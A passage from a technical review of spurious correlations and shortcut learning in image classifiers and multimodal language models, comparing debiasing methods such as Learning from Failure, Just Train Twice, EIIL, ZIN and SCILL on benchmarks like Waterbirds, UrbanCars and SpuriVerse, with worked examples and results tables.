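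Alavi also tested the account on bird photographs with two planted cues, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with neither cue randomised, 93.4% with only the background randomised, 85.8% with only the watermark randomised and 98.2% with both randomised.

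A larger test, on pictures of cats and dogs, planted eight cues and randomised four of them. On images where only the other four cues could mislead, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points. Accuracy got significantly worse on 11 of the 15 combinations of misleading cues and better on none. This is a hard case, because the network started from scratch and the animals were harder to learn than any of the cues. Alavi also discloses using AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs and write the code, so an independent replication would be valuable.

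### Training against one cue and testing on the other

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) ran this experiment on UrbanCars with CLIP features. The method uses pairs of images that differ in only one cue, either the background or the object. It compares the paired features to find the directions in feature space that correspond to that cue, then removes the main ones before training a classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

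| Pairs used | Background misleads | Object misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| 256 varying the background | 88.5 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
| 256 varying the object | 53.9 | 94.1 | 43.8 |
| 128 of each | 79.1 | 85.1 | 71.9 |

Removing the background made a misleading object more harmful, as Alavi's rule predicts. But removing the object raised accuracy under a misleading background by 8.5 points, contrary to the rule. Perhaps CLIP represents cows and fields in overlapping ways, so removing one also removes part of the other. The tuning could also have contributed, because Bai and colleagues used validation images labelled for both cues to choose how many directions to remove. Either way, the transfer between these two visual cues was small, and covering both cues worked much better than relying on transfer.

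UrbanCars is no longer as hard as it was in 2023. *Sebra* reduced all three losses without group labels, to 6.5 points for the background, 7.8 for the object and 17.3 for both. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports 81.2% accuracy on the worst combination of cues, 42 points above a plain classifier on CLIP features. In the same comparison, every method that used a language model to name the cue did worse than the plain classifier. So the Whac-A-Mole effect can be avoided, but only with a method that deals with both cues.

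### 124 shortcuts in vision-language models

The optimistic evidence comes from Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They didn't plant any cues. They looked for shortcuts that vision-language models had already picked up in pretraining, in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
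2. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious cue, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each case, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, which people checked.
5. Yang and colleagues kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

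This left 124 patterns. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model describes the weather as rainy. The largest category is visual predominance (37%), where the model describes the most eye-catching thing in the picture instead of the one in question. The second largest is objects that usually occur together (33%). Some of the others, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, look more like ordinary misperception than a shortcut.

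The last step is a fairly weak filter. With ten pictures on each side, 30 points is a difference of three pictures. If a cue had no effect and a model was right half the time, a gap that large would still appear by chance about 13% of the time, and only one of the three models had to show it. The human check in the second step makes it unlikely that many of the patterns are themselves spurious, but a few may be.

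All 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on the 124 original questions. The best two, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, got 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models got between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% on the originals means little, because these were questions it had already got wrong. On the generated pictures, GPT-4o got 47.0% and o4-mini got the best score, 51.5%. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

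Adding a warning about spurious features to the prompt helped somewhat, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the original questions from 37.9% to 51.6%. Asking that model for step-by-step reasoning made no difference.

### Fine-tuning on some patterns and testing on others

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on about 87 of the patterns and tested them on about 25 others, repeating this with five different splits. "Original" and "generated" refer to pictures of the unseen patterns, and "ordinary" refers to random questions from the source benchmarks. All numbers are accuracies in percent.

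| Fine-tuned on | Llama: original | Llama: generated | Llama: ordinary | Qwen: original | Qwen: generated | Qwen: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 39.2 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 41.9 | 81.2 |
| Original pictures | 59.2 | 60.5 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 80.0 | 79.1 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 38.2 | 79.8 |
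| Generated and ordinary | 71.2 | 68.9 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 74.5 |

Training on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on patterns the models had not trained on. The improvement carried over to real photographs, so the models hadn't just learned a quirk of the image generator. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points for Qwen and nearly 17 for Llama. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, so little of the drop came from fine-tuning itself.

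Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene, and that ordinary accuracy fell because it had partly depended on shortcuts. But the models could have learned a simpler rule of rejecting the most tempting answer, since the answer the cue suggests is wrong in every training picture with a cue. A model that followed this rule would do well on unseen patterns and badly on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right. Methods for visual question answering improved their scores on VQA-CP v2 in much the same way, by avoiding common answers.

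Mixing in ordinary questions reduced the performance drop to about 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Llama, and kept around two-thirds or more of the gain. This suggests that the models learned more than a blanket rule against tempting answers. A better test would show each cue both where it misleads and where it points to the right answer. For example, if the test showed an umbrella in sunshine and an umbrella in rain, only a model that checked the weather would get both right.

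Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy on unseen patterns rose as they replaced more of the ordinary questions with ones containing spurious patterns. They attribute this to the diversity of the patterns, but each replacement also increased the share of questions with a misleading cue, so the experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity.

### Do the two findings conflict?

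The studies differ in scale. UrbanCars has two cues, while SpuriVerse trains on dozens, which should encourage a model to avoid shortcuts in general. The SpuriVerse models also have billions of parameters and extensive pretraining, so they can probably already recognise the right evidence and need only a little more training to use it. Alavi's network for cats and dogs had to learn to recognise the right evidence from scratch.

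The unseen patterns in SpuriVerse are also similar to the training patterns. Yang and colleagues split the patterns at random, so most test patterns share a category with many training patterns. Going from one pair of objects that usually occur together to another pair is a smaller change than going from backgrounds to objects. Holding out a whole category would be a fairer comparison with UrbanCars.

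I think the training data matter most, though.

In UrbanCars, the untreated cue still predicts the label in 95% of the training images, so training consistently rewards the model for using it. In SpuriVerse, the models learned the unseen cues during pretraining, and the fine-tuning data don't systematically reward using them. A general tendency to avoid shortcuts can therefore persist during fine-tuning on SpuriVerse, whereas it would raise the training loss on UrbanCars.

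The two studies also measure different things. SpuriVerse reports average accuracy over the unseen patterns, which could rise even if accuracy on some patterns fell, while UrbanCars reports each combination of cues separately. Both results can therefore be true, and they suggest that transfer is more likely when using the untreated cue no longer helps the model on the training data.

Preference data for reward models are more like UrbanCars. If a visual cue and text cues predict the preferred response in the same dataset, reweighting the data to weaken the text cues leaves the visual cue predictive, unless the new weights happen to weaken it too. Both studies cover only visual cues, so neither shows transfer from text to images, and there was little sign of it in the visual question answering tests.

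Alavi's rule suggests checking pairs in which a visual cue favours the wrong response but the better response is longer. A reward model that uses length may get such pairs right only for that reason, so reweighting against text shortcuts could make it get them wrong. Li, Wen and colleagues split their reward models' accuracy only by whether the text misleads, so their figures can't show whether this happens. Planting a visual cue in preference data and splitting the test pairs four ways, as in UrbanCars, would show whether reducing the text shortcut leaves the visual one weaker, unchanged or more damaging.

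## How do methods without group labels guess where the shortcut fails?

Splitting test pairs by cue requires a label for each cue, which is impossible for cues nobody has noticed. Several methods from 2020 and 2021 try to work without these labels by using a network's early mistakes. If the network learns the shortcut before the intended feature, as is common, the examples it gets wrong early in training are mostly those where the shortcut fails.

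### Networks learn the easy cue first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, examined when this pattern holds. They used Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, with 99% of the training images showing the digit in its usual colour. A network trained to name the digit got only 50.3% right on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% when it was trained without the correlation. When the task was instead to name the colour, the network got 99.97% right, so the equally strong correlation did not reduce accuracy.

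A correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only if the cue is easier to learn than the intended feature. When it is, the loss on examples that fit the cue quickly falls to nearly zero, while the loss on examples that conflict with it rises at first and starts to fall only later.

*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) found a similar asymmetry in medical images. A model trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned which source each X-ray came from, while a model trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of learning who had pneumonia.

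### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks at the same time on the same inputs. The first is meant to become as biased as possible, so it trains with a loss called generalised cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{\,q}$, so examples the network already gets right have relatively more influence than usual. In ordinary training, an example with $p = 0.1$ has nine times as much influence on the score of the correct label as one with $p = 0.9$. With $q = 0.7$, it has only about twice as much. If an easy rule fails on only a few examples, those examples therefore do less to push the network away from it.

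The second network is the one that developers keep. It trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example's loss is multiplied by a "relative difficulty" weight:

$$W = \frac{L_B}{L_B + L_D}$$

where $L_B$ is the biased network's cross-entropy loss on the example and $L_D$ is the second network's.

On the coloured digits, LfF raised accuracy from 50.3% with standard training to 74.0%. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy fell to 49.9%. An ordinary network learns some of the intended feature along with the colour, so its errors don't reliably show which images have misleading colours.

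### The same weight with a different proxy

The relative-difficulty weight has the same form as Li and colleagues' Shortcut-Failure Coefficient (SFC), with the biased network in place of the text-only branch. The losses are also of the same kind, because the Bradley-Terry loss is a cross-entropy on which response won. To bias the proxy, Li and colleagues remove the image, while LfF leaves the input intact and changes the training.

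This difference matters for shortcuts that use the image. A biased network with the full input can learn the skateboard rule, which a text-only branch can't. In the earlier invented example, where the main model's loss was 0.1 if the rule worked and 3 if it failed, SFC favoured the shortcut. Suppose instead that a biased network follows the rule more closely than the main model does, with losses of 0.02 and 5:

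$$W_{\text{rule works}} = \frac{0.02}{0.1+0.02} \approx 0.17, \qquad W_{\text{rule fails}} = \frac{5}{3+5} \approx 0.63$$

The weights now favour the examples that could correct the shortcut.

The biased network has to be more biased than the main one, though. If Li and colleagues simply gave their second branch the image too, the two branches would start out identical and receive the same data, so their losses would stay close and nearly every pair would get a weight of about 0.5.

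### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure. (This is a different Liu from the lead author of DynaCF.)

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Train a new model, counting each example in the error set $\lambda$ times:

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i$$

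In the invented cow and camel data, a first model that relied only on the background would misclassify exactly the 100 conflict images. With $\lambda = 9$, the 50 cows on sand would count as much as the 450 cows on grass.

In practice, an error set can also include many examples where the shortcut works. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the rarest group, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. The published figures imply that landbirds on water made up about another 27%, so the background conflicted with the label in just under half of the set. Most of the rest were waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misclassified these because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds.

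Although the waterbirds on water looked like mistakes, removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, probably because the extra weight on them had also been correcting the imbalance between the two kinds of bird. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the number of images from each group mattered far more than which images they were.

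Keeping the error set fixed also helps. When Liu and colleagues updated it every 10 passes using the final model's own errors, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%. LfF and SFC update their weights continually, but they may avoid this problem because they take the failures from a separate proxy that does not train on those weights.

### Finding the most revealing split

Invariant learning looks for a predictor that works equally well in every environment, but it normally requires a label for each example's environment. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) instead creates artificial environments from a model's failures. Its method, EIIL, splits the training data so that an ordinary model's predictions are as inconsistent as possible across the resulting environments.

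It starts with a fixed reference model $\Phi$ and gives each example $i$ a probability $q_i$ of belonging to an environment. It then chooses these probabilities to maximise

$$\left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\right\rVert \quad \text{at } w=1$$

Multiplying the model's outputs by $w$ makes its predictions more or less confident. The gradient is large if a change in confidence would quickly reduce the loss in that environment.

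In the cow and camel data, a reference model that predicts from the background with 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy over the whole dataset and the gradient is zero. If the 900 images with the usual background go in one environment and the 100 conflict images go in the other, the model is always right in the first, where more confidence would lower the loss, and always wrong in the second, where less confidence would. Creager and colleagues prove that when a reference model uses only the spurious feature, splitting the data by whether that feature agrees with the label maximally violates the invariance principle.

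The last step trains a new model on the inferred environments, using either invariant risk minimisation or group DRO. On a two-class version of coloured digits, accuracy rose from 13.8% with ordinary training to 68.4%, slightly above the 65.5% that invariant risk minimisation reached with the environments supplied by the dataset's designers. The highest possible accuracy was 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong.

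On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7% without group labels. Group DRO, which uses the true groups, reached 84.6%. Partly trained reference models worked better than fully trained ones, which fits the idea that networks learn the background first.

### The labels used for tuning

LfF and JTT train without group labels, but the results above depend on group labels in the validation set. Researchers use those labels to choose settings such as the learning rate, the weight $\lambda$ and when to stop training the first model. To measure how much this matters, Liu and colleagues also chose settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

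| Method | Tuned for the worst group | Tuned for average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | – |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Group DRO, with training group labels | 91.4% | – |

The figure for ordinary training also benefits from the group labels. Other papers report 60% to 63%, probably because they tuned differently. So without group labels, JTT did about as well as ordinary training and LfF did much worse. Both methods also dropped on celebrity faces without group labels, JTT from 81.1% to 40.6% and LfF from 77.2% to 24.4%. Tuning for average accuracy tends to select longer training and weaker regularisation, and both help a network fit the whole training set.

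EIIL also depends on labels for tuning. On a dataset of toxic comments, Creager and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group validation accuracy. For other datasets, they reused settings from earlier studies where possible. They describe the results as optimistic because the earlier studies had used validation data to find those settings.

The number of labels needed can be small. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, although it fell to 76.0% with about 60. Knowing what to label is harder, because people won't record the background unless someone has noticed that it matters.

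### Recent results

Newer methods have nearly closed the gap to group DRO on Waterbirds, but many of them still use group labels in validation. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% for its method, POTER, compared with 90.6% for group DRO. POTER doesn't have to guess where the shortcut fails, because it uses labelled validation images from the conflict groups. It gives more weight to training images of the same class that resemble them.

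Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) reach 88.0% without group labels in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. Their model is a tree that sends correctly classified training images down an "easy" branch and misclassified ones down a "hard" branch, then trains a separate classifier for each. The hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. They choose the tree's depth using the lowest validation accuracy among the groups the tree itself found.

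These methods still use some group information on Waterbirds, because its validation images are balanced across backgrounds, and collecting them that way required knowing about the backgrounds. In a validation set drawn from the same source as the training data, the conflict groups would be tiny and their accuracy hard to estimate.

Another method, ExMap (2024), clusters maps of the image regions that a model relies on. Garg and colleagues list it at 92.5% without group labels, but they took that figure from earlier work, and copied figures are not always comparable. The same table lists EIIL at 87.3%, nearly 9 points higher than Creager and colleagues reported.

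Another option is to generate the balanced validation set. *SAGE* (2026) does this for a method that retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data. Generated images gave up to 88.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.7% for a hand-made set, and up to 82.6% on celebrity faces, compared with 62.8%. But the experiment left out the repeated sampling and regularisation that this retraining method normally uses, which probably weakened the hand-made baseline. Garg and colleagues list the standard version at 86.9%.

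### When errors are a poor guide

Garg and colleagues give a formula for the share of a first model's errors that are conflict examples. Let $\rho$ be the proportion of training examples that fit the shortcut, and $\epsilon$ the proportion of predictions that depart from it. Then

$$P(\text{conflict} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, conflict examples make up 72% of the errors, although they are only 5% of the data. If the shortcut fits 99% of the data instead, their share of the errors drops to 33%. If the model follows the shortcut only half the time, conflict examples are no more common among the errors than in the rest of the data.

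The last case can arise when the intended feature is as easy to learn as the shortcut. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the share of wrong labels in their coloured digits. When few labels were wrong, a digit's shape predicted the label better than its colour did, so the reference model learned the shape. Ordinary training then did well, but EIIL failed. EIIL treats whatever the reference model relies on as the shortcut, so here it would have trained the new model to ignore shape. When they supplied a reference model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every share of wrong labels they tested.

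Nam and colleagues acknowledge that LfF also needs this kind of knowledge, because its user has to judge whether the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature. This judgement takes far less work than labelling every image, but it can't be made from the training data alone.

Wrong labels also add ordinary images to the error set. Suppose that 10% of the labels in the cow and camel data are flipped at random and that the first model still follows the background exactly. It would misclassify 90 mislabelled ordinary images and 90 correctly labelled conflict images, so only half of the error set would be useful. With 30% of the labels flipped, the error set would contain 270 mislabelled ordinary images and 70 correctly labelled conflict images. Generalised cross-entropy can't separate the two kinds. It was originally designed to fit correctly labelled examples first and leave mislabelled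 ones for later.

Jo and colleagues measured how flipped labels affect the worst-group accuracy of AFR and KNN-RAD on Waterbirds. AFR gives more weight to images that a first model fits badly, while KNN-RAD first tries to correct labels by comparing each image with similar ones.

| Labels flipped | Group DRO | AFR | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 58.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
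| 20% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

Group labels didn't protect group DRO, which also concentrates on high losses. POTER did much better because a landbird labelled as a waterbird doesn't resemble the correctly labelled waterbirds in the validation set. Jo and colleagues did not include LfF or JTT in this test, but both depend on the same kind of signal as AFR.

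When the data contains several shortcuts, a model's errors are an ambiguous guide to where each one fails. If the first model relies mainly on one cue, it will correctly classify many examples where only another cue fails, so those examples receive no extra weight. Which cue gets corrected can also be unstable. On UrbanCars, one more pass of training changed which cue JTT corrected.

The signal disappears if the first model fits every training example, as standard networks eventually do on Waterbirds, so JTT has to stop training that model before then. JTT worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse with many fewer or many more.

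Early stopping can't help if the training data contain no conflict examples. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) uses a version of Waterbirds like this, where every training bird is on its usual background.

### What this means for multimodal language models

Nam, Liu, Creager and their colleagues tested their methods on image classifiers and, in some cases, text classifiers, so their results don't show how the methods would work on a multimodal language model. LfF improved UpDn, a much older kind of model, by at most 0.41 points on the VQA-CE counterexamples. The closest test is by Li and colleagues, whose reward models apply LfF's weight to a multimodal language model but use a proxy that isn't given the image.

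A reward model could use LfF's own proxy. A second branch would receive the image and both responses and train with generalised cross-entropy, using the Bradley-Terry probability as $p$. This branch would score the two responses differently, which an image-only branch cannot do, and it could learn a visual or multimodal shortcut that nobody had specified in advance.

But the biased branch would learn whichever shortcut was easiest, and in preference data that is probably in the text. Li and colleagues argue that text-only shortcuts are easier to learn because an image contains so much fine-grained information. If they are right, the biased branch would end up close to their text-only branch, and the weights would do little to counter visual cues. One could balance the text cues in the data first, but that requires knowing what they are.

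Pretraining could also make early errors a less reliable sign of where the shortcut fails, because a model that already recognises objects and reads well may learn to use the intended evidence about as easily as the shortcut.

Tuning $q$ would also be difficult, because it would require pairs on which the unknown shortcut fails. Preference datasets from other sources may contain such pairs, but any dataset used for tuning could no longer serve as an independent out-of-distribution test.

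## Can unknown spurious features be identified from the data alone?

Methods that learn from a network's early errors assume that the spurious cue is the one the network learns first. Without some assumption of this kind, even unlimited data may not reveal which cue is spurious.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions about images, and half of the correct answers are "yes". The text and the image each contain a cue that agrees with the correct answer 80% of the time. For a given correct answer, the two cues are right or wrong independently of each other.

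Half the data come from each of two environments. In world A, the text cue agrees with the answer 80% of the time in both environments, while the image cue agrees 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. The image cue is therefore spurious. In world B, the two cues swap roles.

| Cues that agree with the answer | A, first | A, second | A, pooled | B, first | B, second | B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
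| Both | 72% | 56% | 64% | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Only the text cue | 8% | 24% | 16% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Only the image cue | 18% | 14% | 16% | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Neither | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 6% | 4% |

The two pooled columns are identical, so a developer who has only the pooled data would see the same examples in the same proportions in either world. Any algorithm run on that data would therefore treat the two worlds alike. Collecting more data would only give a more precise estimate of those proportions.

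Suppose that the spurious cue agrees with the answer only 10% of the time once the model is in use. A model that relies on the text gets 80% right in world A and 10% in world B, while a model that relies on the image gets 10% in world A and 80% in world B. A model that uses both cues and guesses between them when they disagree gets 45% in either world.

With environment labels, one can identify the spurious cue as the one whose agreement rate changes across environments. This assumes that the agreement rate of the intended evidence stays stable.

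### The general result

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem isn't limited to special cases. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label $Y$. Their theorem assumes that the input $X$ preserves all the information in the invariant features $X_v$ and the spurious features $X_s$. It also requires $P(X_s,Y)\neq 0$, which presumably means that the spurious features are related to the label.

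For any pooled distribution $P(X,Y)$ of this kind, there is a second process that generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which is spurious in the original process. Input-label pairs alone can't show which process produced them. The theorem doesn't address how plausible the second process is.

Lin and colleagues tested this with two versions of the coloured digits. In the usual version, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere, while its colour agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In their new version, colour agrees 85% of the time everywhere, while shape agrees 80% in one environment and 70% in the other. Pooling the two environments gives 75% agreement for shape and 85% for colour in both versions. In the test data, the spurious cue agrees with the label 10% of the time.

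Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the only method in the table that received environment labels.

| Method | Shape stable: training | Shape stable: test | Colour stable: training | Colour stable: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with environment labels | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

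Each of the three methods without environment labels has almost the same training accuracy in both versions, as expected if it learns the same rule both times. EIIL relies on shape, which is right in the first version and wrong in the second. Ordinary training and LfF rely mostly on colour, so they do worse in the first version and better in the second. Only IRM, which uses environment labels, adapts to the version it is given.

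### How varied the environments have to be

Two environments were enough in these examples because there was only one spurious cue. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, give a condition for larger numbers. In their linear model, the spurious features in environment $e$ are

$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\,Y + \text{noise}$$

where the vector $\mu^{(e)}$ gives the strength of each feature's link with the label. They combine the differences between environments into a matrix:

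$$F = \sum_{e<e'}\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)^{\top}$$

The rank of $F$ is the number of independent directions in which the environments differ. If it equals the number of spurious features, the intended features can be identified, except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly.

For example, suppose a background's link to the label has a strength of 3 in one environment and 2 in another, while a watermark's link has strengths of 2 and 1. The background feature minus the watermark feature then has a strength of 1 in both environments, so a model could rely on this combination as if it were intended evidence. A third environment where both links have a strength of 2 would show that the combination is spurious, because its strength there is 0.

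This condition needs at least one more environment than there are spurious features. It is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer environments may be enough if the spurious features vary in a simple way. If the links are the same in every environment, the intended features can't be identified with any amount of data.

The preference datasets from Li and colleagues' experiments could serve as environments. Longer responses tended to win in VLFeedback and RLHF-V but to lose in POVID, so anyone who kept the source labels when pooling the datasets could see that length is an unstable predictor of preference. But three environments can meet the rank condition for at most two spurious features, and images and text contain many more. The three datasets also define the better response in different ways, so the intended evidence might look unstable too.

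Even identifiable features can be hard to find. Zhou and colleagues construct cases where checking every candidate set works with a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm that found the features would also solve a problem they assume to be computationally hard. Choosing four intended features from 20 gives 4,845 candidate sets to check, while choosing four from 1,000 gives about 41 billion. In their synthetic tests, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search.

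This hardness result concerns the worst case and depends on an unproven assumption. Zhou and colleagues also describe structures that make the search easy. In one, each spurious feature's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments, so one can compute how much each feature's correlation varies and keep the features whose correlations are stable.

Their experiments on real images are weaker evidence that varied environments help. On Waterbirds, the more diverse setting raised IRM's worst-group accuracy from 74% to 86%. But ordinary training, which ignores environment labels, also improved, from 68% to 84%. The more diverse setting had a weaker spurious correlation overall, which probably explains much of both gains.

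### Using the date or place instead of environment labels

Datasets often lack environment labels but record when or where someone collected each example. The ZIN method uses such an auxiliary variable $Z$ to infer environments. It learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that divides the examples into $K$ environments, while also training the model:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

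Here $\Phi$ extracts features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is a separate classifier for environment $k$. $R$ is the loss over all the data, and $R_k$ is the loss in environment $k$. If the separate classifiers do better than the shared one, the features' relation to the label must differ between environments, and the model is penalised. The method searches for the division of the data into environments that makes this penalty largest.

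Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant features if $Z$ meets two conditions, along with some technical assumptions. With $H$ for the uncertainty that remains about the label, the conditions are:

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z)) = H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for every spurious feature }X_s^k\text{ and some }\rho$$

The first condition is that the auxiliary variable adds no information about the label beyond what the intended features provide, and the second is that it makes every spurious feature identifiable. Lin and colleagues also show that ZIN fails if either condition is not met.

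Suppose that in world A, all the data from the first environment are from spring and the rest are from autumn. The text cue leaves an uncertainty of 0.500 nats whether or not the season is known. The image cue leaves 0.500 nats without the season and an average of 0.468 with it. The season therefore meets both conditions. In world B, the same calculation would identify the text cue as spurious.

The auxiliary variable can't be derived from the label. If one environment contained all the "yes" examples and the other all the "no" examples, every feature would look unstable. The same problem rules out letting the method assign examples to environments freely, as EIIL does.

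ZIN did well in a test where the strength of one spurious feature changed over time. In one setting, ZIN's worst accuracy across four test environments was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environment labels, 57.3% for ordinary training and 16.8% for EIIL.

The task on celebrity faces was to recognise smiling, and the spurious feature was gender. ZIN had no gender labels but could use other attributes, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses.

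| Method | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.6% |
| EIIL | 50.5% |
| ZIN with one attribute | 47.6% |
| ZIN with four attributes | 63.5% |
| ZIN with seven attributes | 67.3% |
| IRM with gender labels | 75.0% |

The choice of attributes matters and requires knowledge of the task. One of the seven, high cheekbones, is questionable because smiling changes how cheekbones look, so the attribute may carry information about the label.

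A test on satellite data shows that a poorly chosen auxiliary variable can hurt performance. The task was to classify land cover, with Africa held out for testing. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable but only 62.5% with climate. Climate helps predict what grows in a place, so it violates the first condition. EIIL, which uses no auxiliary variable, reached 64.8%.

For multimodal preference data, the auxiliary variable could be the collection date or the image source. Annotator identity is riskier because annotators may disagree about what makes a response good.

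### Why splitting by errors can hide a second shortcut

A grouping of the training data can take the place of environments, but it must meet two criteria that Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) identify in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*

Their "falsity exposure" criterion requires that no spurious feature, or combination of them, predicts the label equally well in every group. Otherwise a model can use that feature without penalty. The "label balance" criterion requires each group to have the same proportion of each label. Without this balance, a stable cue would look unstable. For example, suppose a cue agrees with the answer 80% of the time, whatever the answer is. When the cue indicates "yes", the answer is "yes" 97% of the time in a group where 90% of the answers are "yes", but only 31% of the time in a group where 10% are.

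Splitting examples by whether a model gets them right can fail the first criterion when there are two spurious cues. Suppose that among 1,000 images the background agrees with the label in 900 and a watermark agrees in 800, independently given the label. A model that uses both cues but follows the background whenever they conflict gets exactly those 900 images right. The watermark agrees with the label in 720 of these 900 images and in 80 of the other 100, so it looks like stable, intended evidence because the rate is 80% in both groups.

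If a text cue and an image cue are independent given the label, splitting the data by where a text-only proxy model fails leaves the image cue equally predictive in both groups. An invariant learning method that used these groups would correct the text shortcut but leave the visual one in place.

Chen and colleagues confirmed the problem on digits with two spurious cues, a colour and a patch. Shape alone allowed at most 75% accuracy. When they chose settings using in-distribution data, ordinary training and EIIL both scored 50.6%. A perfect version of the right/wrong split scored 50.7%, so the problem was the split itself.

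Their own method, SCILL, starts from a reference model meant to capture the spurious cues. It groups examples by the reference model's predictions and keeps dividing the groups until the predictions within each one no longer reveal the label. It then reweights the examples to balance the labels. With the same penalty as EIIL, SCILL scored 62.5% on the digits. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs where shared words are misleading, it scored 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ordinary training.

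SCILL's guarantee assumes a reference model that uses only spurious features and uses them as well as possible. In the two-worlds example, building such a model would require knowing which cue was spurious.

### Finding suspicious parts of an image

Some methods use outside knowledge from evaluation labels, object detectors and language models to find possible spurious features. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) does this for models like CLIP that have been further trained on a smaller set of images and captions. Such a model classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. In the paper's example, most butterfly pictures in the smaller set contain flowers, so the model associates flowers with the word "butterfly".

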